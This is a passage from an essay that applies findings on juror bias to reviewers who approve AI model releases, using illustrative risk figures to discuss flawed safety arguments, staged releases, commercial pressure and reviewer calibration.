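Suppose a reviewer has come to see the argument as stronger than it is, and thinks there is only a 0.2% chance of a flaw. By the same calculation, she puts the overall risk at about 2 in 10,000. If the company accepts risks of up to 5 in 10,000, she will approve a system the company should have rejected.

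Her confidence in the argument rose from 98% to 99.8%. Probably no one could feel the difference, and a juror whose confidence rose by the same amount would give the same verdict. But the odds she gives it are ten times as high as they should be. That distortion isn't extreme compared with the earlier examples, where a leaning towards guilt turned even odds into 16 to 1.

A reviewer can also err in the other direction. The table includes one who exaggerates the odds of a flaw tenfold.

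| Reviewer | Chance of a flaw | Overall risk in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards release | 0.2% | 2 |
| Weighs the argument correctly | 2% | 11 |
| Leans against release | 17% | 86 |

The second kind of bias, towards caution, could needlessly keep a useful system off the market. With a limit of 5 in 10,000, however, the cautious reviewer still makes the correct decision, and only the reviewer who leans towards release makes a mistake. With a limit of 20 in 10,000, only the cautious reviewer would make a mistake. Which bias does more harm therefore depends on the limit, just as bias towards guilt matters more than bias towards innocence when most cases fall short of the threshold for conviction.

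If better safeguards cut the risk stated in the argument from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the overall risk falls only from 11 to 10 in 10,000, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would cut the overall risk to about 6 in 10,000. A company in this position should spend its next month looking for mistakes in the argument rather than refining the estimate.

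The figures of 2% and 5% are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for a real system. In principle, one could use past cases to estimate how often safety arguments are flawed. But to rule out a rate as high as 2% with 95% confidence, one would need to examine about 150 arguments and find no serious flaws in any of them. Waiting for accidents would be much slower, because a flawed argument leads to disaster only 5% of the time in this example. About 2,700 releases would have to pass without a disaster before we could rule out an overall risk of 11 in 10,000.

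### How far are approvals like trials?

Approving a dangerous AI system is like convicting an innocent person, because in both cases someone accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't support. If a coherence shift can cause a wrongful conviction, it could presumably cause a wrongful approval too. But approvals differ from trials in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger.

The main advantage of an approval decision over a trial is that reviewers can ask for more evidence. A reviewer who is unsure whether a safeguard works can have someone attack it for another week, while a juror usually can't order a test of the lighting to check whether an eyewitness could have recognised the defendant. More testing helps most if the reviewer decides beforehand what result would change her mind. Otherwise, she may read a mixed result as good news. People can research a wrong answer and become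 more confident in it, as happened with the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers.

Companies can also release a system in stages. In the example above, suppose a company first gives the system to a small group of users, and this stage has an 80% chance of revealing any flaw in the argument. If no flaw appears, the chance that one exists falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and the overall risk of a full release falls from 11 to 3 in 10,000. The company would then have a sound reason to approve the full release.

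This depends on the flaw showing up early. If the danger is that a terrorist group will use the model to build a weapon, a trial with a few hundred trusted customers will reveal very little. If the trial has only a 5% chance of exposing the flaw, an uneventful result leaves the overall risk above 10 in 10,000. A reviewer who leans towards release may find an uneventful trial equally reassuring whether or not the trial was likely to expose the flaw.

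Approvals of AI models are easier to reverse than most verdicts. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, whereas a wrongly convicted person may wait decades for exoneration. But the company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused. Reviewers may also be less careful if they think they can always fix a mistake later.

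Commercial pressure is a reason to trust approvals less. Jurors gain nothing from either verdict, while a company's reviewers know that a delay could cost their employer a lot of money. The students in Bonn still favoured their side when they had a small financial reason not to. People with a large financial reason to favour release would probably be no less biased, unless their expertise or their fear of causing a disaster offset that incentive.

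A criminal defendant has a lawyer whose job is to attack the prosecution's case. Nobody has to play that part when a company approves its own model, though some companies hire outsiders to look for problems. An opponent might help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an AI model that was right three times out of four. The half who first read arguments for both possible answers moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the others, and were right more often when the model was wrong. They weren't significantly more accurate overall, and their final probabilities were less well calibrated, perhaps because trusting the model was usually the right choice. Hearing both sides may be most useful in the rare cases where a system that usually seems safe is not, which matter most in an approval.

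Where a jury has to be unanimous, one unpersuaded juror can also block a conviction. If the two officers who decide at Anthropic both favour release from the start, they may not have to persuade anyone who doubts it.

Neither jurors nor reviewers learn much from their mistakes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast, which people can base on how often the forecaster has been right. Forecasters get a result every day, but developers of frontier AI release a few major models a year, and a model that causes no disaster may still have been unsafe. Barrett and colleagues also point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the engineering standards for aircraft software and car electronics, which set out how much checking a given level of risk requires.

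However, reviewers make the same kind of decision repeatedly, unlike most jurors, so a company could test whether their ratings of the evidence move towards their decision, which no experiment has measured so far. It could ask them to rate each test result privately when it comes in and again when they decide on release. It could also ask them for the probability of smaller claims that events soon settle, such as that nobody will get past a new safeguard in its first month. A few dozen such predictions would show whether the reviewers are badly overconfident about ordinary failures, although good calibration there wouldn't prove that they can judge the risk of a catastrophe.
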